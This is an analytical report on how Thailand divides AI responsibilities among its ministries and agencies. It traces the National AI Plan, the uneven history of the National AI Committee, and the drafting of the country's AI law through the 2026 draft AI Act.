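# How Thailand divides responsibility for AI among its public agencies

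## The agencies and what each may do about AI

Two ministries divide responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) in Thailand, which has no ministry or agency dedicated to it. The Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (MHESI) is responsible for research, and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (MDES) for digital policy and regulation. Five agencies under these ministries do most of the daily work. Two are under MHESI: the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA) and one of its research centres, the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), which works on AI and is counted separately here. Three are under MDES: the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) and the Digital Economy Promotion Agency (depa). Both ministries work from the National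 AI Strategy and Action Plan for 2022 to 2027 (the National AI Plan). A National AI Committee, chaired by the prime minister, steers the plan.

What each agency may do depends on its founding law, because a Thai state body has only the powers that the law gives it. The main laws here date from 1991, 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT made AI a matter for cabinets, so they cover AI only as part of broader subjects. Much of the overlap between agencies arises because AI falls under computer research for one agency, digital industry for another and electronic commerce for a third.

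### Research: MHESI, NSTDA and NECTEC

MHESI dates from 2019, when the government merged the old science ministry with its higher-education administration. The National Science and Technology Development Act of 1991 set up NSTDA in December that year with autonomy from the ordinary civil service, and the minister chairs its governing board, according to NSTDA's *About us* page.

NSTDA's *อำนาจหน้าที่ สำนักงานพัฒนาวิทยาศาสตร์และเทคโนโลยีแห่งชาติ (สวทช.)* (2025), a summary of the 1991 act, lists the agency's powers in fourteen items. NSTDA may carry out research, give grants, test products, calibrate instruments, train people and propose plans to the minister. It may also hold shares in companies and lend money. None of the items lets it license products, inspect firms or impose fines, though one allows other laws to add duties.

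NECTEC opened on 16 September 1986, five years before its parent, NSTDA, and joined it on 30 December 1991, according to NECTEC's *Profile*. As a centre inside NSTDA, it works with NSTDA's powers. Its best-known AI product is AI for Thai, a platform of more than 60 services for Thai text, images and sound that programmers can plug into their own software. ONDE's *Deep Dive into Thailand's AI Readiness* reports that the platform receives over a million calls a month. With partners, NECTEC also built OpenThaiGPT, an open-source language model for Thai, and then Pathumma LLM, which handles images and audio as well as text. Five government agencies, including the Revenue Department, have run trials.

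Government offices are becoming NECTEC's main audience. Bangkokbiznews' *เนคเทค การันตี AI Chatbot ภาครัฐ ตอบคำถามแม่นยำ ป้องกันข้อมูลรั่ว* (2026) described a shared government chatbot that NSTDA promotes with two bodies outside both ministries. The chatbot was then half a year into a pilot in five agencies. NECTEC vouches for the accuracy of its answers, but this is not an independent assessment because NECTEC developed the chatbot. According to Post Today's *เนคเทคชู 3 ยุทธศาสตร์ AI ภาครัฐไทย ดันสู่การสร้างคุณค่าจริง* (2026), a NECTEC manager told a seminar of executives in November 2026 that the centre's three aims for AI were now sovereignty, trust and value. The manager also urged public-sector leaders to prove results within 90 days.

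NECTEC comes closest to regulation in its testing work. Its Software Quality Testing laboratory (SQUAT) checks AI systems against standards and offers quality assurance for ordinary software (NSTDA, 2026). Testing is voluntary, and a bad result has no legal force of its own. It matters only if a regulator or buyer asks to see it.

NECTEC wants to expand this into a national system. In February 2026 its director, Chai Wutiwiwatchai, spoke of laying the foundations for AI testing laboratories and standards, in The Nation's *Thailand must shift from 'technology user' to 'co-creator' to survive, says NECTEC* (2026). ThaiBiz Taiwan's *Thailand approves THB25bn plan to accelerate AI leadership* names NECTEC as the expected leader of several centres of excellence under the government's 25-billion-baht AI plan, including one for AI product standards. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI),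 a policy think tank, also recommended a dedicated AI testing infrastructure in its *TH AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which suggests that Thailand so far has a laboratory and some projects but no national system. The recommendation is not fully independent, since the report acknowledges that NSTDA and NECTEC led the assessment in Thailand.

### Policy, money and promotion: MDES, ONDE and depa

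MDES and ONDE both date from 16 September 2016, when a law reorganising the ministries took effect. ONDE is an ordinary department within MDES, staffed by civil servants. ETDA and depa are separate legal persons outside the ministry, but MDES supervises them.

ONDE's main job comes from a second law, the *Development of Digitality for Economy and Society Act, B.E. 2560 (2017)* (Office of the Council of State translation), in force since 25 January 2017. The act makes ONDE the secretariat of the National Digital Economy and Society Committee (the DE Committee), the statutory board for all digital policy. ONDE drafts the national digital plan, coordinates the agencies that carry it out and reports on their progress. The act gives it no power to give companies orders. ONDE's own AI work is mostly about skills. For an Association of Southeast Asian Nations project, ONDE (2026) set out to produce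 an AI literacy framework, a catalogue of AI skills and a tool organisations can use to rate their readiness for AI.

The DE Committee is separate from the National AI Committee, although the prime minister chairs both. Eleven ministers, including the science minister, and the governor of the Bank of Thailand sit on it by virtue of their office. Once the cabinet has adopted the digital plan, every state agency must follow it, and the Bureau of the Budget must allocate money accordingly. If an agency and a specialised committee disagree about the agency's plan, the DE Committee's decision is final. The DE Committee can also ask the cabinet to suspend work that departs from the digital plan. If the responsible agency fails to act, a specialised committee may propose that depa or another body take over, subject to cabinet approval.

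On paper, Thailand had a board with authority over both NSTDA and the MDES agencies five years before the National AI Committee existed. NSTDA and depa both have seats on one of the specialised committees. The board's recent work on AI has been narrower. In July 2026 the MDES minister said that Thailand was establishing a national AI governance sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out rules, according to Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026). A month later the DE Committee was still considering one. MLex's *Thailand digital agency weighs AI governance sandbox, 5G-Advanced upgrade* (2026) described a scheme in which MDES would test guidelines with the agencies it supervises, which do not include NECTEC.

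Money comes through the Digital Economy and Society Development Fund (the DE Fund), which the 2017 act places within ONDE. The Fund receives government subsidies, 15 per cent of the state's income from allocating radio frequencies, and 15 per cent of certain other revenues of the telecommunications regulator. The act caps the money from the last two sources at 5 billion baht a financial year, unless the cabinet changes the figure. The Fund may support public or private bodies and individuals if the work benefits public services, makes no profit and does not undercut private competition. It may also give research grants, and it helps pay for ONDE and depa.

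A deputy prime minister chairs the DE Fund's executive committee, and the MDES minister is vice chair. The finance ministry and the budget bureau have seats by right, but MHESI does not. The Fund has still supported work that uses an MHESI agency's equipment. The Phuket News reported that it provided 80 million baht in fiscal 2024 for a language-model project that runs on LANTA, NSTDA's supercomputer. Even so, a research agency under MHESI that applies to the Fund is asking MDES's people for money, and NSTDA has its own grants to give.

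The same act created depa to promote digital industries and the use of digital technology. It may encourage investment, train specialists, enter joint ventures, hold shares and charge for its services. It may also press for changes to intellectual property rules that affect digital businesses. AI falls under this mandate as a digital industry, so depa's role in AI policy is to help firms build, sell and adopt it, but depa cannot require them to do so. The MDES minister can suspend depa's actions when they stray from government policy.

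### Who can give a company an order

Some bodies in this field have "public organisation" after their names. The cabinet sets up a public organisation by royal decree, under a general law of 1999, to provide a public service. It is a legal person with its own board and its own rules on staff and money, and it is quicker to create than a ministry department and freer to hire. But the decree sets it up to provide services, and the state generally needs an act of parliament to impose duties on private companies.

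Both depa and ETDA grew out of public organisations. The 2017 act abolished the Software Industry Promotion Agency, a public organisation dating from 2003, and gave its property to depa. ETDA was still a public organisation when that act passed, and received its own act two years later. An agency's ability to bind a company depends on whether its act gives it a power to supervise somebody. NSTDA and depa each have an act, but neither act contains such a power.

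The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) may supervise businesses connected with electronic transactions. Section 5(6) of the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)*, in ETDA's translation, gives it this power under royal decrees issued under a separate law, the Electronic Transactions Act. In The Nation's *ETDA embraces regulator role*, Surangkana Wayuparb, then ETDA's head, described the new role as balancing regulation with the promotion of digital services.

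ETDA has binding but limited power over AI, most clearly over digital platforms. A royal decree requires certain platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank what users see, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes in *Comprehensive Policy* (2026), and ETDA regulates platform services. An online marketplace must therefore explain its ranking system to ETDA, but a firm that sells AI software to factories probably has no obligations to it, because no decree covers that business as such. ETDA's AI guidelines, which come from its AI Governance Center (the AI Governance Practice Center since mid-2026), are advisory. The draft AI Act, which ETDA is writing, would extend the agency's binding powers.

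ETDA's legal powers also overlap with NECTEC's work. Its act allows it to research digital technology and certify conformity with standards, in both cases for electronic transactions and commerce. OpenGov Asia's *ETDA as a regulator* correctly warned at the time of the reform that agencies' roles would probably still overlap. The table below lists the main tasks by agency, with NSTDA and NECTEC in one column because they share the same legal powers.

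| Task | NSTDA and NECTEC | ONDE | ETDA | depa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Main AI research body | Policy studies | Technology for electronic transactions | Encourages industry research |
| Testing | SQUAT and other laboratories | Readiness tool for organisations | Certification; security exercises | None |
| Promotion | Technology transfer, AI for Thai | AI skills | Electronic commerce, AI governance training | Main promotion body |
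| Guidelines | Test criteria for medical AI | AI literacy framework | Main AI guidelines | None |
| Law-drafting | None | An earlier draft decree on AI | Draft AI Act | May propose intellectual property changes |
| Funding | Research grants, shareholdings | Houses the DE Fund | Support for its own activities | Joint ventures, shareholdings |

Agencies with overlapping roles sometimes cooperate. NECTEC and ONDE promote the readiness tool together, under an agreement with Thai companies and industry bodies that NSTDA announced. NECTEC was also a partner in what ETDA called Thailand's first AI red-teaming event, an exercise in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points, held in July 2026, according to Thairath Online's *ETDA Concludes AI Governance Week 2026* (2026). The overlap is harder on outsiders, who have to work out which agency to approach. The World Bank's *Thailand Digital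 Data Infrastructure Roadmap Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in data policy, where agencies have overlapping mandates and unclear boundaries, and a ministry both makes policy and coordinates it. The World Bank team wrote the report on ETDA's recommendation and with its help, so ETDA, at least, has reason to take the criticism seriously.

### The other bodies that a user of AI meets

The Big Data Institute (BDI), a public organisation under MDES, promotes the use of large data sets and, as of June 2026, was drafting the next phase of the National AI Plan. The Digital Government Development Agency, another public organisation, reports to the Office of the Prime Minister and helps state offices put their services online and exchange data. The Office of the Personal Data Protection Committee enforces the 2019 data protection law and can issue binding orders to public and private bodies.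 The National Cyber Security Agency is responsible for the security of important computer systems and published guidelines on securing AI in September 2025.

Regulators of single industries have also issued guidance on AI. In the same month, the Bank of Thailand issued principles for how banks and payment firms should manage AI risk, and the securities and insurance regulators have their own. Tilleke & Gibbins point out that some of these documents are not binding but that the regulators expect firms to follow them. Because the Bank of Thailand supervises banks, its advice may well influence them more in practice than ETDA's.

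### An illustration: a hospital buys a diagnostic tool

To see how the agencies' mandates interact, suppose a public hospital wants to buy software that finds hip fractures on X-ray images. This type of product exists.

NSTDA's *AISaMD Demo Day* (2026) describes a scheme for testing medical AI in which NSTDA's laboratories test the products, the Thai Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees legal compliance, and the Radiological Society of Thailand sets clinical criteria and selects the reference images. By March 2026, five products had gone through the tests, including a hip fracture detector. The hospital should ask the seller for the NSTDA results and for proof of registration with the FDA, the only agency that can keep an unregistered device off the market. If the hospital also worries that someone could tamper with the software, NECTEC could address this through SQUAT, and ETDA through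 its red-teaming work.

Several agencies offer guidance on how to run the tool. ETDA provides AI guidelines and training. ONDE and NECTEC offer the readiness tool, which addresses much the same question but focuses on skills and organisation. As a state body, the hospital could also try the Digital Government Development Agency. It may consult all of them, and none of their advice outranks the rest. It may find little help with the purchase itself, since TDRI recommended in 2025 that Thailand establish an AI procurement guideline.

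The Office of the Personal Data Protection Committee is responsible for the data rules. Its draft AI guidelines of February 2026 would have the hospital's contract forbid the seller from training models on patient data, and would require an impact assessment for high-risk AI. A hospital that processes health data on a large scale may also have to appoint a data protection officer, and a draft from July 2026 suggests 100,000 patients as an indicator of large scale. The hospital would turn to the National Cyber Security Agency for the security of the system.

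Funding is the second matter that two agencies could handle. The DE Fund can support a state body that improves a public service, and NSTDA can pay for research, such as a trial comparing the software with the hospital's own radiologists. depa is a more natural partner for the company that makes the software. A hospital that only wants to buy a finished product is not a good fit for the Fund or a research grant, and would most likely have to pay from its ordinary budget.

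## The National AI Committee, 2022 to 2026

In the hospital example, nobody decides which agency should lead. At the national level, the National AI Committee is responsible for that decision. Its purpose is to carry out a plan that MHESI and MDES wrote together.

### A plan from two ministries

Work on the plan began in 2020 with workshops for government agencies and meetings with companies. The government set up a working committee in February 2021 to continue the draft, and the cabinet approved the result on 26 July 2022. *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, an account by people who worked on the plan, gives these dates and says the motive was Thailand's slip in the consultancy Oxford Insights' Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index. Thailand had scored zero for vision because it had no formal AI strategy. The account dates the slip to 2021, after drafting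 had begun, so it cannot have been the original reason, though it probably added urgency. The ministries' draft of January 2022 cites the 2020 index, in which Thailand ranked 60th, and aims for 50th or better.

The plan has five strategies. The draft's executive summary describes the work under each but names no lead agencies, so the last column of this table is inferred from the agencies' legal mandates.

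| Strategy | Main work | Target by 2027 | Agencies with the closest mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethics, law and regulation | Guidelines, rules, public education | 600,000 people aware of AI ethics; one AI law or regulation in force | ETDA |
| 2. Infrastructure | High-performance computing, data links, a shared national platform | Investment in digital infrastructure up 10 per cent a year | NSTDA and MDES |
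| 3. People and education | Training, scholarships, work with foreign experts | 30,000 more people in AI-related work | MHESI, with ONDE on basic skills |
| 4. Research and innovation | Core technology and applied research | 100 prototypes; 48 billion baht of impact in 2027 | NSTDA and NECTEC |
| 5. Adoption | Use in government and industry, sandboxes, standards | 600 organisations using AI innovations | depa, with NECTEC and ETDA on standards |

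Only the strategies on regulation and research each fall mostly to one ministry. The others need both, so someone has to decide who leads and who pays. The draft gave this role to a National AI Committee, which would set policy, consider support measures and coordinate the different sectors. A secretariat office would be mainly responsible for the committee's business, and the committee might appoint subcommittees. The executive summary calls the committee necessary but does not propose an act of parliament to create it.

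The plan has two phases. The first ran in 2022 and 2023 and consisted of eight pilot projects, mainly on infrastructure. It focused on government services, food and agriculture, and health care. The second runs from 2024 to 2027 and adds seven more sectors, including education, finance and manufacturing.

### The committee under four prime ministers

Thailand has had four prime ministers since the cabinet approved the plan, and each change of government has raised the question of whether the committee still existed. The committee's legal basis is hard to establish under any of the four prime ministers.

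| Prime minister | Basis of the committee | Secretariat | Meetings with a known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayut Chan-o-cha, to August 2023 | Appointment in 2022, exact instrument unclear | MHESI and MDES jointly | 8 December 2022 |
| Srettha Thavisin, August 2023 to August 2024 | A new committee in preparation at MDES | Unclear | None |
| Paetongtarn Shinawatra, August 2024 to August 2025 | Government approval in April 2025; a further decision by the DE Committee in August | Unclear | 1 May 2025 |
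| Anutin Charnvirakul, from September 2025 | A new version in late 2025, exact instrument unclear | Unclear | None |

Prayut's committee first met more than four months after the cabinet approved the plan, with about a year of the first phase left. According to NSTDA, the committee agreed that day on a plan to train at least 13,500 people a year, from researchers to other professionals who need only basic AI skills, and on a central platform for AI services on the government's shared cloud. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) says more than 40 stakeholders participated in the committee. NSTDA and NECTEC acted for MHESI in its half of the secretariat.

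The people who worked on the plan expected four subcommittees, subject to the committee's approval. It is unclear whether the committee appointed all four, but there was a working level beneath the prime minister. In 2023 the Bangkok Post described NECTEC's director, Chai Wutiwiwatchai, as deputy chairman of a steering committee for the plan and reported that a working group was preparing the second phase.

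Srettha was due to discuss that phase at a meeting of the DE Committee in May 2024, according to Foreign Brief's *Thai commission to hold meeting on AI*. The DE Committee has its own act and a permanent secretariat in ONDE, so it could deal with the plan whether or not a National AI Committee was in place. MDES was preparing a new AI committee that year, but the Constitutional Court removed Srettha in August, and there is no sign that the new committee met under him.

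The government approved Paetongtarn's committee in April 2025. *Thailand establishes National AI Committee to boost competitiveness* (2025) names the MDES minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, as vice-chairman and lists both ministries, depa and the National Innovation Agency among the members. According to the same article, the first meeting was expected in early April. Paetongtarn chaired it on 1 May, according to *Government Aims to Develop Thailand into AI Regional Hub*, from Thailand's Public Relations Department. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Sets Course Toward AI and Digital Leadership* (2025) also calls it the first meeting. The previous meeting with a firm date was almost two and a half years earlier, though Prayut's committee may have met again in 2023 without attracting much notice.

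In August 2025, The Nation's *Thai Government Approves Major Digital Strategy* (2025) reported that the DE Committee, chaired by Prasert, had "established" a National AI Committee to implement the AI action plan, although one had already met in May. The Constitutional Court had suspended Paetongtarn in July, so the government may have wanted to give the committee a basis that did not depend on her. Or the DE Committee may only have endorsed the existing committee, and the newspaper may have mistaken it for a new one. The reported goals (talent and innovation, competitiveness, and social and environmental problems) closely match the three aims of the 2022 plan, which makes a wholly new body unlikely. If the DE Committee did create or adopt the AI committee, the AI committee would at least sit under a body with a basis in statute.

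Anutin's version of the committee dates from his short first term, which began in September 2025. He dissolved parliament on 12 December. By April 2026 he was leading a second government, and the prime minister's secretariat drew up a chart of the committees that rest on an act or a formal regulation, showing who chairs each one. The chart lists the DE Committee under the prime minister but omits the National AI Committee, even from the bodies that the government had abolished or was about to abolish. This suggests that the National AI Committee still had no basis in an act or formal regulation. It does not prove that the committee had lapsed, because the chart would leave out a committee that rests only on an order or a cabinet resolution.

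The same chart shows why a joint committee matters. One deputy prime minister oversees MDES and another oversees MHESI, so the prime minister is the lowest-ranking official with authority over both. Space policy has a standing National Space Policy Committee, with the deputy who oversees MDES as chairman and the deputy who oversees MHESI as vice-chairman, but the chart shows no equivalent for AI.

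In June 2026 NECTEC's director was still hoping for a first meeting that month, and expected the committee to become permanent. The opposition leader, Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut, said that the prime minister had not convened the committee since the change of government, although it was the country's highest policy body on AI, according to a June 2026 report on the news site RYT9. Natthaphong had a motive to make the government look idle, but the director, who helps run the plan, did not, and their accounts agree. It is fairly safe to conclude that the committee had not met under Anutin by mid-June.

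No reports have surfaced of a meeting since then or of a direct reply from the government. Natthaphong had raised the matter while attacking TH-AI Passport, a 1.6-billion-baht scheme to give Thais access to AI tools. Anutin defended the scheme in August, when registration opened, but the remarks RYT9 reported on 19 August were about its benefits and delay.

In the meantime, other bodies dealt with AI. A member of the opposition's digital team said that TH-AI Passport had gone to the economic cabinet in November 2025. Thairath's *DE Board Approves Stronger AI Governance* (2026) reported that the digital board approved AI governance guidelines on 30 June 2026, at a meeting chaired by the MDES minister. The article's full name for the board differs slightly from that of the DE Committee, so this may have been one of the DE Committee's specialised committees. In August, the board planned its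 trial of AI guidelines and told ONDE to evaluate the old digital plan and set indicators that measure real results, according to Bangkokbiznews (August 2026). MDES therefore had a working forum for AI, with a secretariat that it did not have to share with MHESI.

### Targets, money and who did the counting

The plan's results are difficult to judge because the targets kept changing. The most quoted figure, 30,000, was originally the number of people the plan would bring into AI-related work over six years, or 5,000 a year. At its first meeting, the committee approved training for 13,500 people a year, which would come to 67,500 from 2023 to 2027. In 2023, according to the Bangkok Post, the committee prepared to ask the incoming government for 1 billion baht to create 30,000 AI jobs in three years. That is about 33,000 baht a job, which would pay for a course but probably not a scholarship.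 It is unclear whether the government granted the money.

Officials have since claimed a total of 50,000 people, which would exceed the target of 30,000 ahead of schedule. The original target was for people in AI-related work, but a researcher with a doctorate and an accountant who has taken a short course both count towards the 2022 training plan. A breakdown by level would make the claim much more informative. The figure also appears to be the officials' own count. UNESCO's report recommended in 2025 that Thailand develop a mechanism to monitor and evaluate the strategy, which suggests that it still lacked an adequate one three years into the plan.

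The figures on adoption have a similar weakness. NSTDA and ETDA, which both have work to do under the plan, surveyed businesses in ten sectors in May and June 2023. They wrote to 3,529 organisations and received 565 replies. About 86 of the respondents (15.2 per cent) already used AI, and 56.7 per cent planned to. The target is 600 organisations by 2027. Organisations with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the 15.2 per cent may well be too high for Thai business as a whole. But with a 16 per cent response rate, the survey will have missed many users, so the total number was almost certainly above 86. The survey is a useful starting point, but it cannot show whether the plan caused any organisation to adopt AI.

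The plan's targets included having one AI law or regulation in force, but the draft AI Act was still out for public comment in July 2026.

Paetongtarn's committee then set much larger targets. Prasert announced two-year goals of 10 million AI users, 90,000 AI professionals and 50,000 AI developers, according to The Nation's *Thailand outlines ambitious AI strategy to become regional hub* (2025). The developer goal is separate from the 50,000 people whom officials say they have already trained. Professionals and developers together come to 70,000 a year, fourteen times the yearly rate in the original plan. A definition of "professional" would help show whether the committee had become more ambitious or was counting more loosely.

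The committee also approved a larger sum for AI, 25 billion baht for the fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to Yong's *Thailand approves US$770 million to drive AI adoption*. It is unclear whether it did so on 1 May or at a later meeting. The 2023 request covered only workforce development, so the two sums are not directly comparable. Prasert also spoke of at least 500 billion baht of investment in infrastructure such as data centres and cloud systems. Much of that would be private money from Thailand and abroad, and some might have been invested even without the committee.

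The committee's approval also does not give agencies the money. They still have to get it through the annual budget or from a fund, and the prime minister who chaired the committee was out of office before fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. How much of the 25 billion baht the agencies have received matters more than the total, but it is still unclear.

### Continuity without meetings

UNESCO's assessment is the closest to an outside view of how well the agencies worked together. It draws on consultations, surveys and interviews with more than 30 institutions, and finds critical gaps in policy coherence and institutional coordination. Directly after listing separate initiatives, including AI ethics guidelines from both NSTDA and ETDA, one agency from each ministry, it describes implementation as "fragmented" and the state's capacity to oversee AI as "nascent". Its recommendations include national-level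 AI governance, which was supposed to be the committee's job.

NSTDA and NECTEC, which led the data gathering, also helped to run the arrangement being assessed, and NECTEC helped design and print the report. Such involvement would normally lead to a more favourable assessment, so the report's criticism of coordination deserves some weight. Bias is more likely in the achievements it credits to the plan and in any suggestion that the solution is more work for research agencies.

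One reading of the years since 2022 is that officials kept the plan going as politicians came and went. Chai told the Bangkok Post in 2023 that AI would stay in the national strategy whichever coalition governed. He was right about the plan itself, whose five strategies survived. NECTEC continued to build Thai language models, and ETDA continued to write guidelines. Chai was still NECTEC's director in early 2026.

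On the second reading, the National AI Committee had no statute and so lapsed with each government, and the plan lost the one body that could make the two ministries agree. The DE Committee's record supports this. It has its own act and a permanent secretariat, and it took up AI under Srettha, Paetongtarn and Anutin despite going through the same elections and court rulings. Only one National AI Committee meeting in the four years since December 2022 has a firm date.

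The two readings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Agencies continued to train people and write guidelines, which they could do under their own laws and with their own budgets. The committee was needed to move money between ministries or decide whether NSTDA or ETDA should speak for the state on AI ethics, and UNESCO found the gaps in these areas.

The lack of a statute made it easy for the National AI Committee to become inactive, but Anutin could have revived it and apparently had other priorities. A prime minister can set up a committee quickly. Anutin created a national semiconductor policy committee in June 2026 by signing an order, as Xinhua's *Thailand establishes national committee to push semiconductors as new economic engine* (2026) reported. In September he opened the first meeting of a Data Center Board, according to Thairath's *Anutin Issues Policy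 to Data Center Board* (2026). A permanent legal basis would give the National AI Committee a secretariat and a place in the budget, but would not by itself ensure that the prime minister attended its meetings.

The next test of continuity is the phase of the plan that BDI, an MDES agency, is drafting. MDES and MHESI produced the 2022 plan jointly, with NECTEC on the MHESI side of the secretariat. The case for continuity depends largely on the same officials staying in charge, which may no longer be true. MHESI can still influence the draft through NECTEC, which helps run the current plan, or object to it in cabinet. But if the committee does not meet before the draft is finished, MHESI may have no formal say until the main choices have been made.

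## Writing the rules: two draft laws, one bill and the guidelines

The National AI Plan calls for one AI law or regulation in force by 2027. By 2023 Thailand had two drafts, one from ONDE and one from ETDA. Because MDES oversees both agencies, its minister could have chosen between the drafts without involving the prime minister or a joint committee.

### Two drafts from one ministry

ONDE's 2022 draft was a royal decree on businesses that use AI systems. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes its aims as transparency, safety and fairness in commercial AI. Like the AI Act that the European Union (EU) was then negotiating, the draft sorted systems by risk. It would have banned systems that manipulate people subliminally, score them on their social behaviour, process sensitive attributes or use biometric data to identify them in real time in public places. According to the blog of Kosada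 Law, a law office, high-risk systems would also have needed prior approval. Norton Rose Fulbright does not mention this requirement, so it is less certain than the bans.

ETDA's 2023 draft act to promote AI innovation provided for state-backed testing centres, data sharing between government and companies, and model contract terms to make early projects cheaper to arrange. Kosada Law adds that the draft had a risk classification too. If both drafts had become law, a company might have faced two official ways of classifying its product's risk.

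The drafts' legal forms were an odd match for their contents. The cabinet can issue a royal decree without a vote in parliament, but only within the limits of an existing act. A new act takes longer but can create new powers. ONDE put its bans in a decree, the weaker form, while ETDA drafted an act that consisted largely of support measures, some of which may not have needed a law at all.

It is unclear who would have enforced ONDE's decree. ONDE itself cannot give orders to companies, but ETDA can supervise businesses under decrees that rest on the Electronic Transactions Act. If ONDE meant to use that act, ETDA would probably have enforced the decree. ETDA's own draft needed a regulator less, because the testing centres and data sharing it covered mainly need an agency to run them.

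### From two drafts to one bill

Neither draft became law. On 2 May 2025, after a two-year lull, ETDA presented principles for a single AI law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). ETDA explained that the earlier drafts had followed the EU's framework and needed revision to suit Thai law and newer technology. It first asked for comments by 9 June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, gives 23 June as the closing date, so ETDA seems to have extended the deadline.

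The permanent secretary of MDES said the government was ready to back the principles (Leesa-nguansuk and Tortermvasana, 2025, *New AI law wins government support*). About 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, sent comments. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* describes these as broadly favourable, with doubts about whether the regulators of individual industries were ready to supervise AI. ETDA missed its target of taking the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025, and the full bill, the draft AI Act, appeared a year later.

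Sources give two dates for the bill's release. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July 2026 and expected a hearing of about 30 days. Digital Policy Alert and another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), both give 9 July for the release and 14 August for the end of the consultation. Tun-atiruj's *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* (2026) described a copy of the text on 7 July, two days before the later release date. The most likely explanation is that ETDA let the draft circulate from about 2 July, during its AI Governance Week, and opened the formal consultation on 9 July.

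ETDA still has to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text. The ministry then asks the cabinet for approval in principle, and the bill goes through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) puts the time needed at six to 24 months. If that period starts at the end of the consultation, the law would come into force between February 2027 and August 2028, so the plan could end without meeting its target.

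In late August, the news site The Active (2026) reported preparations to take the bill forward. ETDA was still promoting it on 18 November, according to PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026). There is no sign that the cabinet had approved it by then.

### Who would do what under the draft AI Act

The bill moves several decisions away from the bodies that the 2025 principles had chosen for them.

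| Decision | Principles of 2025 | Bill of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | Two committees, one for policy and one to monitor risks | National AI Committee with powers in statute |
| Which AI to ban | Enforcement agency or industry regulators | Two kinds named in the bill; the committee may add more |
| Which AI is high-risk | Enforcement agency or industry regulators | The cabinet, by royal decree |
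| Stopping a service | Joint order by the enforcement agency and industry regulators | A court, at the regulator's request and with the minister's approval |
| Blocking access in Thailand | MDES orders internet providers to do it | A court orders internet providers to do it |
| Central regulator | ETDA's AI Governance Center | Probably ETDA |

Sources disagree about whether the committee in the bill is new. Tanaset (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, calls it a new, legally empowered National AI Committee. According to Digital Policy Alert, the bill would designate the existing committee, which has so far had no clear legal basis. It is more likely that the bill would give new legal force to the existing committee, because Tanaset also writes that it would put into statute what has been informal guidance under a prime minister's committee.

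Under the bill, besides adding to the list of banned systems, the committee could set compulsory contract terms for AI companies that serve government or critical infrastructure, and require some AI services of national importance to process their data in Thailand. Missed committee meetings have so far mostly delayed the government, but companies would then depend on the committee for binding rules.

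It is unclear which agency would serve as the committee's secretariat. MHESI and MDES shared that role in 2022. If the final text gives it to an MDES agency alone, MHESI will lose its part in preparing the committee's business.

According to Tilleke & Gibbins, ETDA can order a company to correct inadequate safeguards, but it needs the minister's approval and a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. If the company still does not comply, ETDA must petition the court again to block the system. Tanaset writes, in less detail, that the agency could order corrections, suspend a service or block a system outright. The approval and court requirements protect companies from a hasty regulator, though they could slow the response to a dangerous system. Fines run from 1 million to 5 million baht.

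Rajah & Tann Asia finds that the bill does not clearly name a single regulator, and expects industry regulators to write the detailed requirements. Tun-atiruj also describes broad powers for these regulators. The 2025 principles set out a workable division in which each regulator would handle its own industry and a central agency would coordinate them and cover the gaps. The bill probably keeps something similar, but a company whose product spans two industries would want the final text to make the division clear.

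Much of the bill's effect depends on later decrees. The cabinet could designate high-risk systems in health, among other fields, but until it did so, the hospital's fracture detector from the earlier example would not be subject to the high-risk duties, even with the act in force. Afterwards the Thai FDA would be the natural supervisor, since it already registers medical devices, but ETDA might also have a claim to the role. Decrees would also set out which systems need notification, registration or a licence, and which are exempt. The bill's rules on risk control and serious incidents would take effect 180 days after publication, so the cabinet would need to issue its first list of high-risk systems by then for the rules to have their full effect.

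BDI would provide the data-sharing infrastructure, a service role that suits a public organisation. This would add to the influence MDES already has through BDI's work on the next phase of the National AI Plan.

The role of MHESI's agencies is less clear. Tilleke & Gibbins' account of the bill names neither NSTDA nor NECTEC, although NECTEC already tests AI and, according to Tun-atiruj, the bill covers standards and certification. The bill exempts research and development before a product's release, which would exclude most laboratory work. NECTEC's public services, such as AI for Thai, would probably fall under the act, and an agency of the other ministry could then supervise NECTEC.

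### What delayed the law

Kosada Law calls the ONDE and ETDA drafts "competing approaches", which suggests rivalry between the agencies held up the law. The timing gives this some support, since the lull followed the second draft and ended when ETDA presented merged principles. Both agencies had also put work into drafts that someone then had to reconcile.

But the split cannot explain what happened after the merger. ETDA was leading the work by May 2025, and it still took 14 months to produce a bill for consultation. There is also no direct evidence that either agency blocked the other. One draft mainly restricted AI and the other mainly promoted it, so a minister who wanted a law quickly could have combined them in 2023.

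Politics explains the later delay better. ETDA's cabinet deadline fell in the month the Constitutional Court suspended Paetongtarn. Parliament was dissolved that December, leaving no House of Representatives to pass a bill until after the election. The changes of government in 2023 and 2024 may also have slowed the earlier drafts, but officials kept drafting, and a decree would not have needed parliament.

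The EU's legislation is a plausible cause of the lull. Thai officials had studied it since 2022, and drafters who had used it as a model may have waited for the final text, which the EU did not adopt until 2024. ETDA's remark in 2025 that the old drafts needed revision fits this explanation but does not show that anyone waited.

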